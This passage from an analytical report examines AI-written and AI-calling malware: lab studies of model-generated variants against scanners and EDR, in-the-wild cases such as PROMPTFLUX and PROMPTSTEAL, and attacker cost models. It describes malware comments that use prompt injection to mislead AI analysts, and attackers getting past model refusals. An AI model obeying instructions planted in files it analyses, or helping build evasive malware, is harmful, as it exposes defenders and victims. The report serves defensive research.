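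The victims' own staff were the first to find evidence of an intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43%. An outside party notified the victims in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers notified the victims 44% of the time. Some short dwell times are therefore not evidence of good detection, because the count ends when a ransom note arrives, just as it does when an alert fires.

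Both companies have commercial interests, and neither sees a representative sample of organizations. CrowdStrike sells EDR, so its customers have all bought monitoring. Mandiant sees organizations that called in investigators, which probably means the more serious cases. Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*, advised companies to move from static controls to behavioral analytics and "AI-boosted defenses", and Google, which owns Mandiant, sells both. Yet Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to "fundamental human and systemic failures" rather than to AI, which carries some weight given Google's interest in selling AI defenses.

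### Signatures as the cheap first filter

Security products still use signatures alongside behavioral detection. Nachenberg presented behavior blocking as an additional layer and predicted that signature scanning "will never go away". A scanner can stop a known file before it runs and does damage. It can also usually name the malware, and it causes few false alarms. Even Forrest and colleagues meant their method to complement older ones, and suggested that a future system might store signatures of known intrusions, much as the immune system keeps a memory of earlier infections.

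Running the quick signature check first can clear away the large volume of old malware still in circulation, such as Allaple and Virut, before slower methods and human analysts have to deal with it. If a company switched its scanner off, attackers could reuse old files without paying for a crypter, and the company's EDR software would have to catch every one of those files after it had started to run.

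Scanners may partly explain the low share of malware in CrowdStrike's detections, because criminals who know that a malicious file is likely to be caught have a reason to steal a password instead.

### Where nobody watches behavior

There is little public data on how many organizations have no EDR, but the gaps are better documented by type of device. Routers, firewalls and the gateways that let employees connect from home often cannot run EDR. Neither can many hypervisors, the programs that run a company's virtual machines. CrowdStrike also counts employees' own devices and contractors' systems among the machines that companies do not manage. A large company with good monitoring on every laptop may still have all of these devices and systems.

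Attackers take advantage of these gaps. CrowdStrike found that in 40% of the 2025 intrusions in which China-linked groups exploited a software flaw, they targeted one of these devices at the edge of the network. Mandiant found that intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies continuing access to such devices, lasted 393 days on average. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how an intrusion began was usually gone by the time they discovered it.

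The least protected organizations are probably small ones with no security staff. They can buy EDR software, but someone still has to read the alerts, and the worked example shows how much work that can be. A managed service like CrowdStrike's will do this for a fee. Many of the obstacles Nachenberg listed in 2002 likewise had more to do with running the products than with whether they could detect a virus.

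These gaps also determine where disguising a malicious file helps an attacker. On a router with no security software, an undisguised file works as well as a disguised one. Disguise helps most on computers where a signature scanner is the only defense, and no one has published a reliable count of those computers.

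## Laboratory tests of malware variants written by language models, 2023 to 2026

Within two months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, security researchers were using it to write malicious code that differed from one request to the next. The first demonstrations showed that a language model could produce such variants but did not measure how often they escaped detection. Later studies did, mostly with scanners that examine a file's contents rather than its behavior.

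### The first demonstrations

CyberArk's *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* (2023) describes a program that fetches its malicious code from ChatGPT while it runs on the victim's computer. CyberArk, a security company, wrote that such malware could "easily evade security products" with very little effort by the attacker. To show that the code could vary, CyberArk presented two versions of one piece of code that did the same job in different ways. The post reports no test against a security product and no detection rate. According to SoS-VO's *Security Experts Develop Method of Generating 'Highly Evasive' Polymorphic Malware Using ChatGPT*, most anti-malware products could miss the malware, but CyberArk's researchers needed weeks to build the prototype.

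In March 2023 another company, HYAS, demonstrated BlackMamba, a keylogger that, while running, has a language model write new code to record keystrokes. Dark Reading covered it under the headline *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), but Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ransomware 3.0* that HYAS offered no performance evaluation.

Raz and colleagues at New York University built a prototype in which a model writes new ransomware code on every run. They tested whether a model could carry out each step of a ransomware attack on a computer the attacker had already infected, and what traces it would leave. They argued that the constantly changing code makes traditional defenses ineffective, but they excluded techniques for evading EDR from the attack they studied.

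### Rewritten scripts against one company's classifier

*Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2024) describes a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team had a model rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript files and discarded any version that behaved differently from the original. The company's own machine-learning classifier then classified the rewritten scripts as harmless 88% of the time.

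This was a hard test for the classifier because Unit 42 could check the classifier's score throughout the rewriting, which a criminal normally could not do. The evidence about other companies' products is more limited, because Unit 42 reported significant drops in detection on VirusTotal but gave figures for only one script. Thirteen products had flagged the original script, and none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later.

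Unit 42 also compared the model with a popular tool that disguises JavaScript automatically. The text of the model's scripts was about as random as ordinary code, while the tool's output was more random and so easier to recognize. This is a plausible advantage for the model, but Unit 42 did not report how many of the tool's scripts got past the same classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the model would help a criminal who already has the tool.

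Unit 42 also used the same rewriting to improve the classifier. It made 10,000 scripts by rewriting malicious examples from 2021 or earlier and added them to the training data. The classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 onward rose by 10%. These variants were made to train a detector, although the headline of The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) presents them as a threat. Unit 42 did not report attacking the retrained classifier again, so nobody knows how far the 88% would have fallen.

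### Ten programs and 618 variants

*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ten Windows malware programs with public source code. A free model running on a single graphics card rewrote parts of each program in six general ways, producing 618 variants. The team submitted them to VirusTotal and a similar service, Hybrid Analysis, whose scanners rely mainly on signatures and other checks of the file itself.

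On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the program they came from. The table shows the averages for seven of the ten programs.

| Program | Type | Scanners that detected the original | Scanners that detected a variant, on average | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | Virus | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | Ransomware | 66% | 50% | 56% |
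| HiddenVNC | Remote control | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | Payment-card theft | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | General crimeware | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Babuk (encrypting part) | Ransomware | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| Conti (encrypting part) | Ransomware | 65% | 64% | 20% |

Exeinfector, the shortest program at 230 lines, showed the biggest improvement. Detection of Babuk and Conti, each written by a well-known ransomware group, hardly changed.

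An attacker's chances are hard to estimate from an average over dozens of scanners, because a victim usually runs only one. The average Conti variant got past 36% of the scanners, barely more than the 35% that the original got past. A criminal with access to a private testing service could find out which scanners a variant gets past.

To check whether the variants with reduced detection still worked, Akil and colleagues recorded each variant's requests to the operating system and compared their order with the original program's. The share that still worked ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for RedPetya, another ransomware program. The average detection rates include the broken variants, so the rates for working variants may be different.

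The human labor took 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant. One of the researchers, an expert in this kind of malware, spent that time fixing errors that stopped the model's code from compiling into a program. The researcher deliberately left the code's logic alone, so variants that compiled but no longer did their job stayed broken. The average was about 94 seconds per variant with reduced detection. If that average applied to Conti, where one in five such variants worked, each working variant would have taken about eight minutes of an expert's time, plus the time needed to find out which one worked.

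Akil and colleagues also compared their variants with those of Malguise, an earlier research tool that alters finished programs without using a language model. On VirusTotal, the language model's variants had detection rates 2 to 6 percentage points lower than Malguise's for three programs and nearly 2 points higher for a fourth. Akil and colleagues called the improvement marginal. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one variant of each program and had aimed it at a different detector.

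The paper's highest success rate against a machine-learning classifier, 91%, came from one program rewritten in one way. The team tried three classifiers, but two detected none of the ten original programs and the third detected only four, which left four programs to test. Each was rewritten in six ways, and in 15 of the 24 combinations of program and rewriting method, no variant got past the classifier.

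Saha and Shukla's *MalGEN* (2025) reports much lower detection for programs that models wrote from scratch. On average, 3.8% to 7.1% of more than 75 scanners on VirusTotal flagged a sample, depending on the model. Saha and Shukla attribute the low rates to structural differences that existing detectors don't capture, and warn that a low rate does not make a sample harmless. But these samples had no earlier version for a signature to match, and neither would a new program written by a person. Attributing the low rates to AI would require comparing these samples with new handwritten malware that did the same things.

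### Two hundred working programs

Hortea and colleagues studied the variation itself in May 2026 by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write the same small data-stealing program 200 times. Each program had one part to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and one to join the other three. The researchers gave the model only a description of the job for the first 100 programs. For the other 100, they also told it to make each program different from the ones before it.

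The researchers counted only programs that worked. Each had to find the right files in a sealed test environment and send them to a simulated server, where the data had to decrypt to exact copies of the originals. This makes the measurements of variation much easier to interpret than those for LLMalMorph, because many of LLMalMorph's variants no longer worked.

They measured variation in two ways. Structural distance compares how two programs are built. Software first turns each program into a tree, much like the diagram of a sentence in a grammar lesson, and then counts how many elements it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one tree into the other:

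structural distance = changes needed ÷ number of elements in the larger tree

If it takes 20 changes to turn a 50-element program into a 40-element one, the distance is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. Identical programs have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1.

Semantic distance is meant to compare what programs do. A separate model, trained on code, converts each program into a long list of numbers, so that programs with similar purposes get similar lists. The distance is close to 0 when the lists are nearly proportional. For example, the two wordings of the notepad prank would differ somewhat in structure but be close in meaning.

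| Part of the program | Mean structural distance: job only → told to vary | Mean semantic distance: job only → told to vary | Left ungrouped by clustering when told to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.065 → 0.076 | 93% |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 → 0.43 | 0.12 → 0.11 | 88% |
| Sending them | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.10 | 2% |
| Joining the parts | 0.085 → 0.38 | 0.025 → 0.14 | 90% |

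The model varied its code a good deal without instruction. Telling it to vary the code increased the average structural distance by no more than 0.05 for three of the four parts. The distance increased more for the joining part, which the model had written almost the same way every time without that instruction.

### Clusters and signatures

Analysts use clustering software to group new files so that they can study one file from each group instead of all of them. When Hortea and colleagues ran such software on the structural distances, it left ungrouped about nine in ten of the deliberately varied copies of three of the parts. An analyst relying on this method would have had to examine those copies one by one.

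The instruction had the opposite effect on the sending part. Clustering left 81% of these copies ungrouped without the instruction but only 2% with it, and nearly all the copies made with it fell into two families. Telling a model to vary its code can apparently produce new recurring patterns, which are as useful to a defender as the old ones.

For three of the parts, clustering by semantic distance put the deliberately varied copies into one group per part. All 100 encryption routines used different designs, yet the code-reading model treated them as nearly equivalent. Hortea and colleagues consider this a danger because a defender's software could not tell the variants apart. But the grouping may help a defender who wants to recognize a malware family, as long as harmless programs that search for, encrypt or send files, such as backup software, don't end up in the same group. The study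 included no harmless programs for comparison.

Ordinary signatures did far better than structural clustering. The researchers looked for short sequences of code elements that many copies shared, and counted how many of these signatures a scanner would need to catch all 100 copies of a part. The sending and joining parts needed only one each, and no part needed more than three. The encryption part needed up to three when the model wasn't trying to vary its code and up to two when it was, even though the structural distance was higher in the second case.

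One signature was enough to detect the complete programs because each contained all four parts, but a scanner given only the file-finding or encryption part might need two or three signatures.

The result probably overstates how well signatures work. Hortea and colleagues chose the signatures after looking at all 100 copies, then tested them on the same 100. Even if the signatures had caught all of 100 new copies, the true miss rate could have been as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To avoid false alarms, the researchers excluded sequences made up only of common elements of the programming language, but they did not measure how often the remaining signatures occurred in harmless software.

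The study's design may also explain the shared sequences. The researchers had specified how the four parts should connect, so every copy had to include the same connections. They describe the model as treating these connections as unchangeable, but it might have varied them too if it had chosen them itself.

The study did not test behavioral detection, which might have caught the copies, since they all searched for files, encrypted them and sent them off the machine.

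### What the $0.41 to $0.73 covers

The lower figure is the cost of a program written without the instruction to vary, and the higher figure is the cost of one written with it. Both include the model provider's discount for text that a customer sends repeatedly. At list prices, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16.

These costs cover only the calls in which the model wrote code. The model also wrote tests for the first three parts, which took about three more calls per program. If each of those calls cost as much as an average writing call for the cheaper programs, testing would add about a third of a dollar. The costs also leave out the researchers' work building the system. An attacker could still get a new working program for a dollar or two.

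The instruction to vary added 72 cents to each program at list prices. It made the programs differ more in structure but didn't help them evade the signatures. Packers were often free more than a decade earlier, so a low price alone doesn't show that an attacker gained anything.

### When broken code counts as diverse

Hortea and colleagues also asked seven much smaller models, which can run on an ordinary computer, to write only the file-finding part. In 19,771 attempts, the five smallest models produced nothing that worked, and the next largest succeeded about once in 200. The largest produced 126 working outputs in 2,480 attempts (5.1%).

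Those 126 outputs were more diverse than Claude's by both measures. Their mean structural distance was 0.45, against 0.35 for the copies Claude wrote without the instruction to vary. Their mean semantic distance was 0.42, more than six times Claude's 0.065. Judged by these scores alone, the small model would seem to be the better mutation engine.

When the researchers read the code, they found stray sentences in the middle of files, calls to functions that did not exist, and unclosed blocks. The outputs differed because they were faulty in different ways. The paper counts these outputs as functional, which is somewhat puzzling because an unclosed block would normally stop a program from running. Perhaps the test for this part was too lenient, or some of the description applies to the failed attempts.

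Broken code can raise a diversity score because a program can fail in far more ways than it can work. Two pages of random characters would differ more from each other than any two working versions of the same program. A low detection rate can also be misleading when variants are broken. Most of the Conti variants, for example, had lost some of their original behavior. A count of variants is therefore of little use unless the researchers have first removed the ones that don't work.

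The paper concludes that current open models are too unreliable for this purpose, but the largest one it tested had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The year before, Akil and colleagues got many working variants from a free model with 22 billion parameters, with some human help. Models stronger than Claude Opus 4.6 have appeared since the study, so its success rates and costs describe an older generation.

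### A test against installed security products

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a more realistic test. The researchers asked AI agents to get three publicly available remote-control programs running on Windows machines protected by commercial security products. Five low-cost models each tried every combination of the three programs and six products, for a total of 90 runs. A run succeeded if the security product did not stop the program during about 80 seconds of monitoring, and the researchers could then send it a command and transfer files in both directions.

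The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs (79%), and four in five of those successes took half an hour or less. They found and fixed their own errors, whereas in the LLMalMorph study an expert spent nearly 14 hours on that work. The agents got past one product in all 15 attempts and another in only five.

One to four weeks later, Yuan and colleagues gave the products 24 hours to update and ran the 71 successful files again. Sixty-two (87%) still worked. In 2007 a Storm variant had often disappeared by the time a signature for it was ready, so a file that lasts for weeks could be more useful to an attacker than a constant supply of new ones. But these files had never left the laboratory, and vendors would probably have learned to detect them sooner if criminals had sent them to thousands of people.

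The test was lenient on the malware because an alert did not count as a failure. Yuan and colleagues explain that the products offer no consistent way to collect their alerts, and that an attacker may not care about an alert if the program keeps running. But an attacker who needs days inside a network would care, because an alert can lead an analyst to disconnect the computer. The remote-control programs also did very little during the test. Ransomware that overwrote hundreds of documents would have given behavioral detection much more to react to. Yuan and colleagues also describe all six products as EDR, but they list the one that stopped nothing as an antivirus program.

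Part of the agents' success came from human expertise. Yuan and colleagues gave the agents a collection of published evasion methods and code. When the researchers withheld it from two of the models, successes in 18 runs fell from 17 to 13 for one model and from 15 to 9 for the other. Fifty of the 71 successes in the main test used the same general method. A vendor that learned to block that method could stop many different-looking files at once, much as scanners once recognized the Mutation Engine whatever virus it disguised.

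For comparison, Yuan and colleagues also tested the three remote-control programs without any disguise, and these got past the products in 3 of 18 cases. The agents clearly improved on that. But security companies know these programs well, and a criminal would probably have put one through a crypter before using it. Judging the agents' 79% therefore requires knowing how often crypted versions would have got past the same six products.

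## AI-enabled malware found in use, 2025 and 2026

Outside the laboratory, "AI malware" can mean a program that a model helped to write, a program that sends requests to a model while it runs, or an ordinary malicious program with a name like "ChatGPT installer". Reports often group the three together, although they pose different problems. In the first kind, the model is used only before the attack, and the resulting file runs like any other. The second kind can receive new code or commands on the victim's computer during the attack, but it loses that ability if the model's provider cuts off its access. The third kind differs from other malware only in its name, which may tempt more people to run it.

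Most of the AI-related threats seen by Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' systems, involved fake AI software. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases between July 2025 and June 2026 that carried an AI tag. Only 34 were AI-related threats. In 25 others, programmers' legitimate AI tools had set off behavioral detection, and the remaining 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Sophos added four cases from other investigations. In 30 of the resulting 38, attackers offered fake AI software. They used AI themselves in only three, and Sophos had not confirmed any malware in its own data that called a model while running.

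### What Google reported, November 2025 to May 2026

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as the first malware families Google had seen calling a language model while running.

PROMPTFLUX is the closest of these programs to a mutation engine. Its author meant it to use Gemini, Google's model, to rewrite its source code so that antivirus software would not recognize it, and one version was supposed to do this every hour. But the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device. There is no evidence that a rewritten copy ever evaded a scanner. Each new copy also had to contain the same Gemini access key and the same instructions for the next rewrite, which might have given scanners a way to detect it.

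APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, for commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents. It runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations, but did not report how many computers the malware reached.

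A signature scanner cannot match PROMPTSTEAL's commands because they are not in the file, but the file does contain the requests for those commands as fixed text. The commands do routine jobs, and a programmer could have written them into the program in advance with less risk that one would fail. It is therefore unclear what APT28 gained from using the model, and the group may have just been testing the technique.

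Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) added HONESTCUE, malware that dates from September 2025. It prompts Gemini for the source code of a small program that downloads and runs another, then compiles the small program in memory without saving it to disk. The prompts look harmless on their own because plenty of legitimate software downloads files. Google thought the design was probably meant to evade network monitoring and scanners that check stored files. But it named no victims, and it suspected that HONESTCUE was a proof of concept that a single developer or small group was still working on, partly because one person or account had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, perhaps to test them.

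Google's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described two malware programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from suspected Russian intrusions aimed at Ukrainian organizations. Both contain filler code, written by an AI model, that does nothing for the attack. LONGSTREAM's filler checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Comments in CANFAIL's source code identify the unused blocks, probably because the attacker asked the model for inert code and left its explanations in place.

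Malware has used padding since the 1260 virus. But a model can write filler that looks like ordinary administrative work, which might mislead an analyst or a classifier for longer than random instructions would. Google's report includes no detection rates, so it doesn't show whether the filler helped the malware evade detection.

The same report covers PROMPTSPY, an Android program, first found by the security company ESET, that gives an attacker remote control of a phone. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with the places to tap or swipe. The program uses these instructions to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helps it keep running. No mutation engine could do anything similar, but this use of AI doesn't change what the malicious file looks like. Google named no victims and found no copies in its app store.

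| Malware | What the model does | Known use against victims | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program while it runs | None | Intended, but the author had switched the function off |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands while the program runs | Used against Ukraine; number of victims unknown | No result reported |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code for the next stage while the program runs | None reported | Intended |
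| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote filler code before the attack | Used in intrusions aimed at Ukrainian organizations | Intended; no detection rates |
| PROMPTSPY | Chooses where to tap on a phone's screen | None reported | Helps the program keep running, without disguising the file |

Google did not show in any of these cases that AI-written variation had got a file past a security product. In some malware, the calls to AI models do not work. Unit 42 used the term "AI theater" for a data-stealing program whose connection to an OpenAI model was broken, according to a summary of its study in SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026).

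### AI-written parts in ordinary intrusions

The better evidence of harm concerns malware that a model helped to write before it was deployed. In early 2026, a ransomware group used Slopoly, a program that a model had probably written. According to VPN Central's *IBM links Hive0163 to AI-assisted Slopoly malware used for persistent access*, IBM's researchers considered it "mediocre at best", yet it kept the group's access to a victim's server open for more than a week.

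North Korean hackers whom the security company Expel considered relatively unskilled ran a much larger operation. *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions* reports that the group used tools from OpenAI and other American companies for almost every part of its campaign, including the malware and the websites of fake companies. The group put password-stealing malware on more than 2,000 computers, mostly those of cryptocurrency developers. If it could not have written this malware or built the websites itself, AI gave it uplift, but variation between files contributed little to that uplift. The group could have bought malware instead, and its victims first had to be fooled by the fake companies.

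Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* shows in more detail how one AI-written script fit into an attack. On 3 June 2026 an intruder used stolen login details to open a remote desktop session on a company's Windows server. Within minutes the intruder ran the script, which listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later the intruder brought in a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data, and then a well-known tool for finding shared folders.

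Huntress, a security company, recovered the script from Windows logs and had little doubt that a model had written it. Its title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder had kept pasting error messages into a chat until the code ran. The script tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a person would have picked one or two. One of the five contained an example server name that the intruder had forgotten to replace. The script also produced a neatly formatted web page summarizing the stolen information, which the intruder probably had not asked for.

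The script was new, so no scanner could have had a signature for it, whereas a standard tool for the same job would have been easy to recognize. There is little sign that this difference changed the outcome. The intruder already had a working password, used a known tool later in the same attack, and made no effort to avoid detection. The script still had to query the network's directory, which left traces in the logs however the code was written. Huntress concluded that AI had not changed the underlying attack. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* had said much the same about earlier cases, in which AI-written scripts made attacks faster and noisier but triggered the same alerts.

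Sophos's clearest case also involved a new program, a remote-control tool. The attacker's public code repository recorded which account made each change to the tool, and one of the two accounts belonged to Claude working as a coding agent. The attacker got in through a machine that Sophos did not monitor, but behavioral detection flagged the tool as soon as it reached a monitored computer. In another case, ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, which left the victim unable to pay. The use of AI to write the program may explain the mistake, but Sophos stressed that the evidence for AI in that attack was circumstantial.

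### Twelve samples out of 405

These cases do not show how common such malware is. McBroom (2026) tried to measure this for Unit 42 in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*. The study started with 405 files from public collections, published research and an in-house analysis service. Each had some connection with AI, even if only "ChatGPT" in the name of a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency. Unit 42 then searched the records of its parent company's customers for these files.

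Twelve of the 405, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their own defenses, or conventional malware with an AI name. Some had settings that ruled out a real attack, such as a ransom payment address that nobody could collect from.

The twelve are also weak examples of AI-enabled malware. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe a model helped write. The study gives seven versions in its text but eight in its list of files, and the total of twelve requires eight. The most widespread file was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations, and its only connection with AI seems to have been its theme. McBroom describes none of the twelve as calling a model while running.

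FunkSec's developer built the seven versions in six days, which McBroom takes as a sign of AI help. This pace is weak evidence, because programmers often rebuild a program several times a day, and in 2010 some customers of pay-per-install services released new files faster than FunkSec's developer did, just by repacking.

The company says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, but this is a vendor's claim about its own products. The study also mentions alerts for every FunkSec version "that executed on an endpoint", so some copies may have started running before the software stopped them.

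The 3% figure has more serious limits. The computers all belonged to one vendor's customers, who had paid for endpoint protection. The customer records end in June 2025, 14 months before the study came out, so they could not include samples first used after that. Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and HONESTCUE three months later. The search also matched only exact copies of the 405 files. If a program had produced a different file for each victim, the search would have missed every one except the copy already in the collection. This makes it a poor method for measuring malware that varies.

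Unit 42 could also include only files that someone had linked to AI. If an attacker deletes the model's chatty comments, or uses the model for only one function, the file looks handwritten. Such files might be common on customers' machines but missing from the study.

The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary malware. Files in public collections often reach few real computers. Berbew, for example, was the largest family on VirusTotal in 2021 but turned up on very few computers. The 3% figure is weak evidence about AI in particular unless 405 conventional samples would have turned up much more often.

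Arctic Wolf, another security company, found far more files by searching malware collections for signs of AI, such as tutorial-style comments or source citations that a chatbot had left in the code. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files matched its rules. About 1,800 of them (8%) contained code for calling an AI model while running, mostly for simple jobs like choosing names or writing messages. Arctic Wolf could link only about 310 of the 22,331 files (1.4%) to targeted attacks, known attackers or criminal groups. Some of the rest could not have worked because they began by loading a software library that does not exist.

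Signature scanners detected nothing in 39% of these files when Arctic Wolf collected them, which its researchers took as a sign of active evasion or new construction. But a miss rate that high was not new, since antivirus products had missed 48% of the malicious files in the 2019 study of company networks. The two samples are too different for a close comparison, and the 39% may include broken or harmless files.

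### Google's "industrial-scale" use

Google's May report describes a shift from early AI-enabled operations to the "industrial-scale application" of AI models in attackers' work. It gives a very different impression from Unit 42's study, which counted malicious files on computers, because it covers everything that attackers do with models. They most commonly use them for research and troubleshooting, and almost none of what they do with models leaves a recognizable file on a victim's machine.

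Google's strongest evidence for its phrase concerns how attackers get access to models. Its analysts found attackers using tools that register accounts automatically, combine accounts from several providers, and hide who is sending the requests. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known software flaws and check attack code. Google also reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believed criminals had used AI to develop the exploit. These findings suggest that some groups use AI heavily, but the report does not estimate how many groups or attacks are involved.

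There is much less evidence for disguised malware. The May report lists four families with AI-based disguises (PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM) and calls such efforts "often experimental". Three months earlier, Google had seen no breakthrough by government-backed groups that fundamentally changed the threat. The report's examples do not support the description "industrial-scale" for polymorphic malware, though it may be fair for how some attackers use models.

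Both companies' conclusions suit their businesses. Palo Alto Networks sells the products that Unit 42 found sufficient, and Google sells AI defenses against the threat it describes.

Google's reports have since focused on AI agents that run existing hacking tools with little supervision. In September its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said people could assume that all attackers use AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, the label "written with AI" will soon be uninformative for malware. In November the company announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. But Hultquist said that the attacks exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, without "groundbreaking methods", according to Mancini (2026), in *Google*, for The Hill.

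### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Security companies now give suspicious files to language models too, and some malware writers have responded by putting messages to those models in their code. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text, so it may follow a sentence in the file that reads like an instruction instead of treating it as part of the file to be analyzed.

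Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 such samples for Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group. They came from four malware families and dated from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top of the script, addressed to AI systems, describes it as a harmless program that only calculates prime numbers and needs no analysis, but the script contains no code for calculating them.

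The comment has no effect when the program runs, and it is easy to copy. Over the next 15 months, at least four other people or groups put it, word for word, into nine unrelated scripts. They may never have tested it, so its spread does not prove that it works. There is also some doubt about the original script's purpose. Google lists FRUITSHELL as seen in real operations, while Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission.

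In Talos's tests, the most effective of these techniques changed the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. The consequences depend on what the defender lets the model decide. If the model only helps an analyst read code, a wrong answer may waste some of the analyst's time, but other checks can still catch the file. If the model can close an alert without human review, the same error could let an attack continue.

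Fetterman points out that the message must be in plain text for the model to read it, so defenders can always search for it. A comment that attackers copy word for word is an excellent signature. Attackers can reword the message, but a sentence addressed to an AI system is suspicious in any wording, because legitimate programs have little reason to include one. Security companies can also follow Talos's recommendation and build their tools so that the model never treats text from a file as an instruction.

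### Dependence on model providers

The mutation engines of the 1990s did not depend on an outside provider. Malware that calls a hosted model needs an internet connection, a valid account or access key, and a model that will produce the requested output. The provider can withdraw the last two. When Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX, it cut off every copy that relied on them. It did the same for PROMPTSPY.

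The provider can also see what attackers ask for. An Iranian government group pasted one of its own scripts into Gemini for help. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used them to disrupt the campaign. A criminal who buys a crypter runs a similar risk if the seller is an undercover police officer or keeps records that the police later seize.

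Attackers have found several ways to weaken this control. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new access key without reinstalling it. Attackers with pools of accounts are less affected by losing one. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, which are also sold on a black market. In one case from Google's September report, covered by SecurityBrief, an intruder broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. The provider would then see a paying customer with a good history, and shutting off access could also interrupt the victim's work.

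Model refusals are another check, but requests like HONESTCUE's give a model little reason to refuse. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that attackers could get around refusals without sophisticated techniques.

None of these controls affects malware that has already been written. For example, closing the account of CANFAIL's author would not remove the filler code from copies in circulation.

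Providers have the least control over open-weight models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Users can also edit these models to remove their tendency to refuse, and share the edited versions. In April 2026, someone promoted an uncensored build of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, in the internal chats of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen. The chats later leaked, and Sophos published the exchange. It shows interest in such a model but doesn't establish that the group used it in an attack.

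Criminal services still seem to prefer hosted models. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware, but it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models, and closed the accounts it could identify. Possible reasons for the preference are the better quality of hosted models and the difficulty and expense of running a large model.

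Size also makes it hard to put a capable model inside the malware. The model that PROMPTSTEAL called has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they still take up 16 gigabytes, more than most office computers can spare. PROMPTSTEAL therefore used a copy hosted by the company Hugging Face, which could cut off the malware's access even though the model was free to download. The much smaller models that Hortea and colleagues tested would fit on an ordinary computer, but they almost never produced working code.

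An attacker can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on a rented server and sending victims only the finished files. The infected computers then don't need to contact a model provider, and no model provider has an account to close. Defenders can still look for the server and try to block it or shut it down.

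## What cheaper variants change in an attacker's costs

Besides the expense of disguising a malicious file, an attacker may have to pay for servers, stolen passwords, other people's work and a way to launder the money. Most attempts fail. A language model that writes cheaper variants can save the attacker at most what the variants used to cost, unless the new variants also succeed more often.

### Cost per success

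A simple formula combines the two effects:

expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

In an invented example, each attempt costs an attacker $100, including $5 for a variant from a crypting service, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The attacker needs 100 attempts per success on average, so each success costs about $10,000. The table shows how that cost changes with the price of the variant and the success rate.

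| Situation | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | 1% | $10,000 |
| A model writes the variant for $0.50 | $95.50 | 1% | $9,550 |
| The variant is free | $95 | 1% | $9,500 |
| The success rate doubles | $100 | 2% | $5,000 |
| The variant is free, but a new defense halves the success rate | $95 | 0.5% | $19,000 |

Variants made up only 5% of the attacker's cost, so making them free would save no more than that. Raising the success rate from 1% to about 1.05% would save as much per successful attack as cutting the price of variants by 90%.

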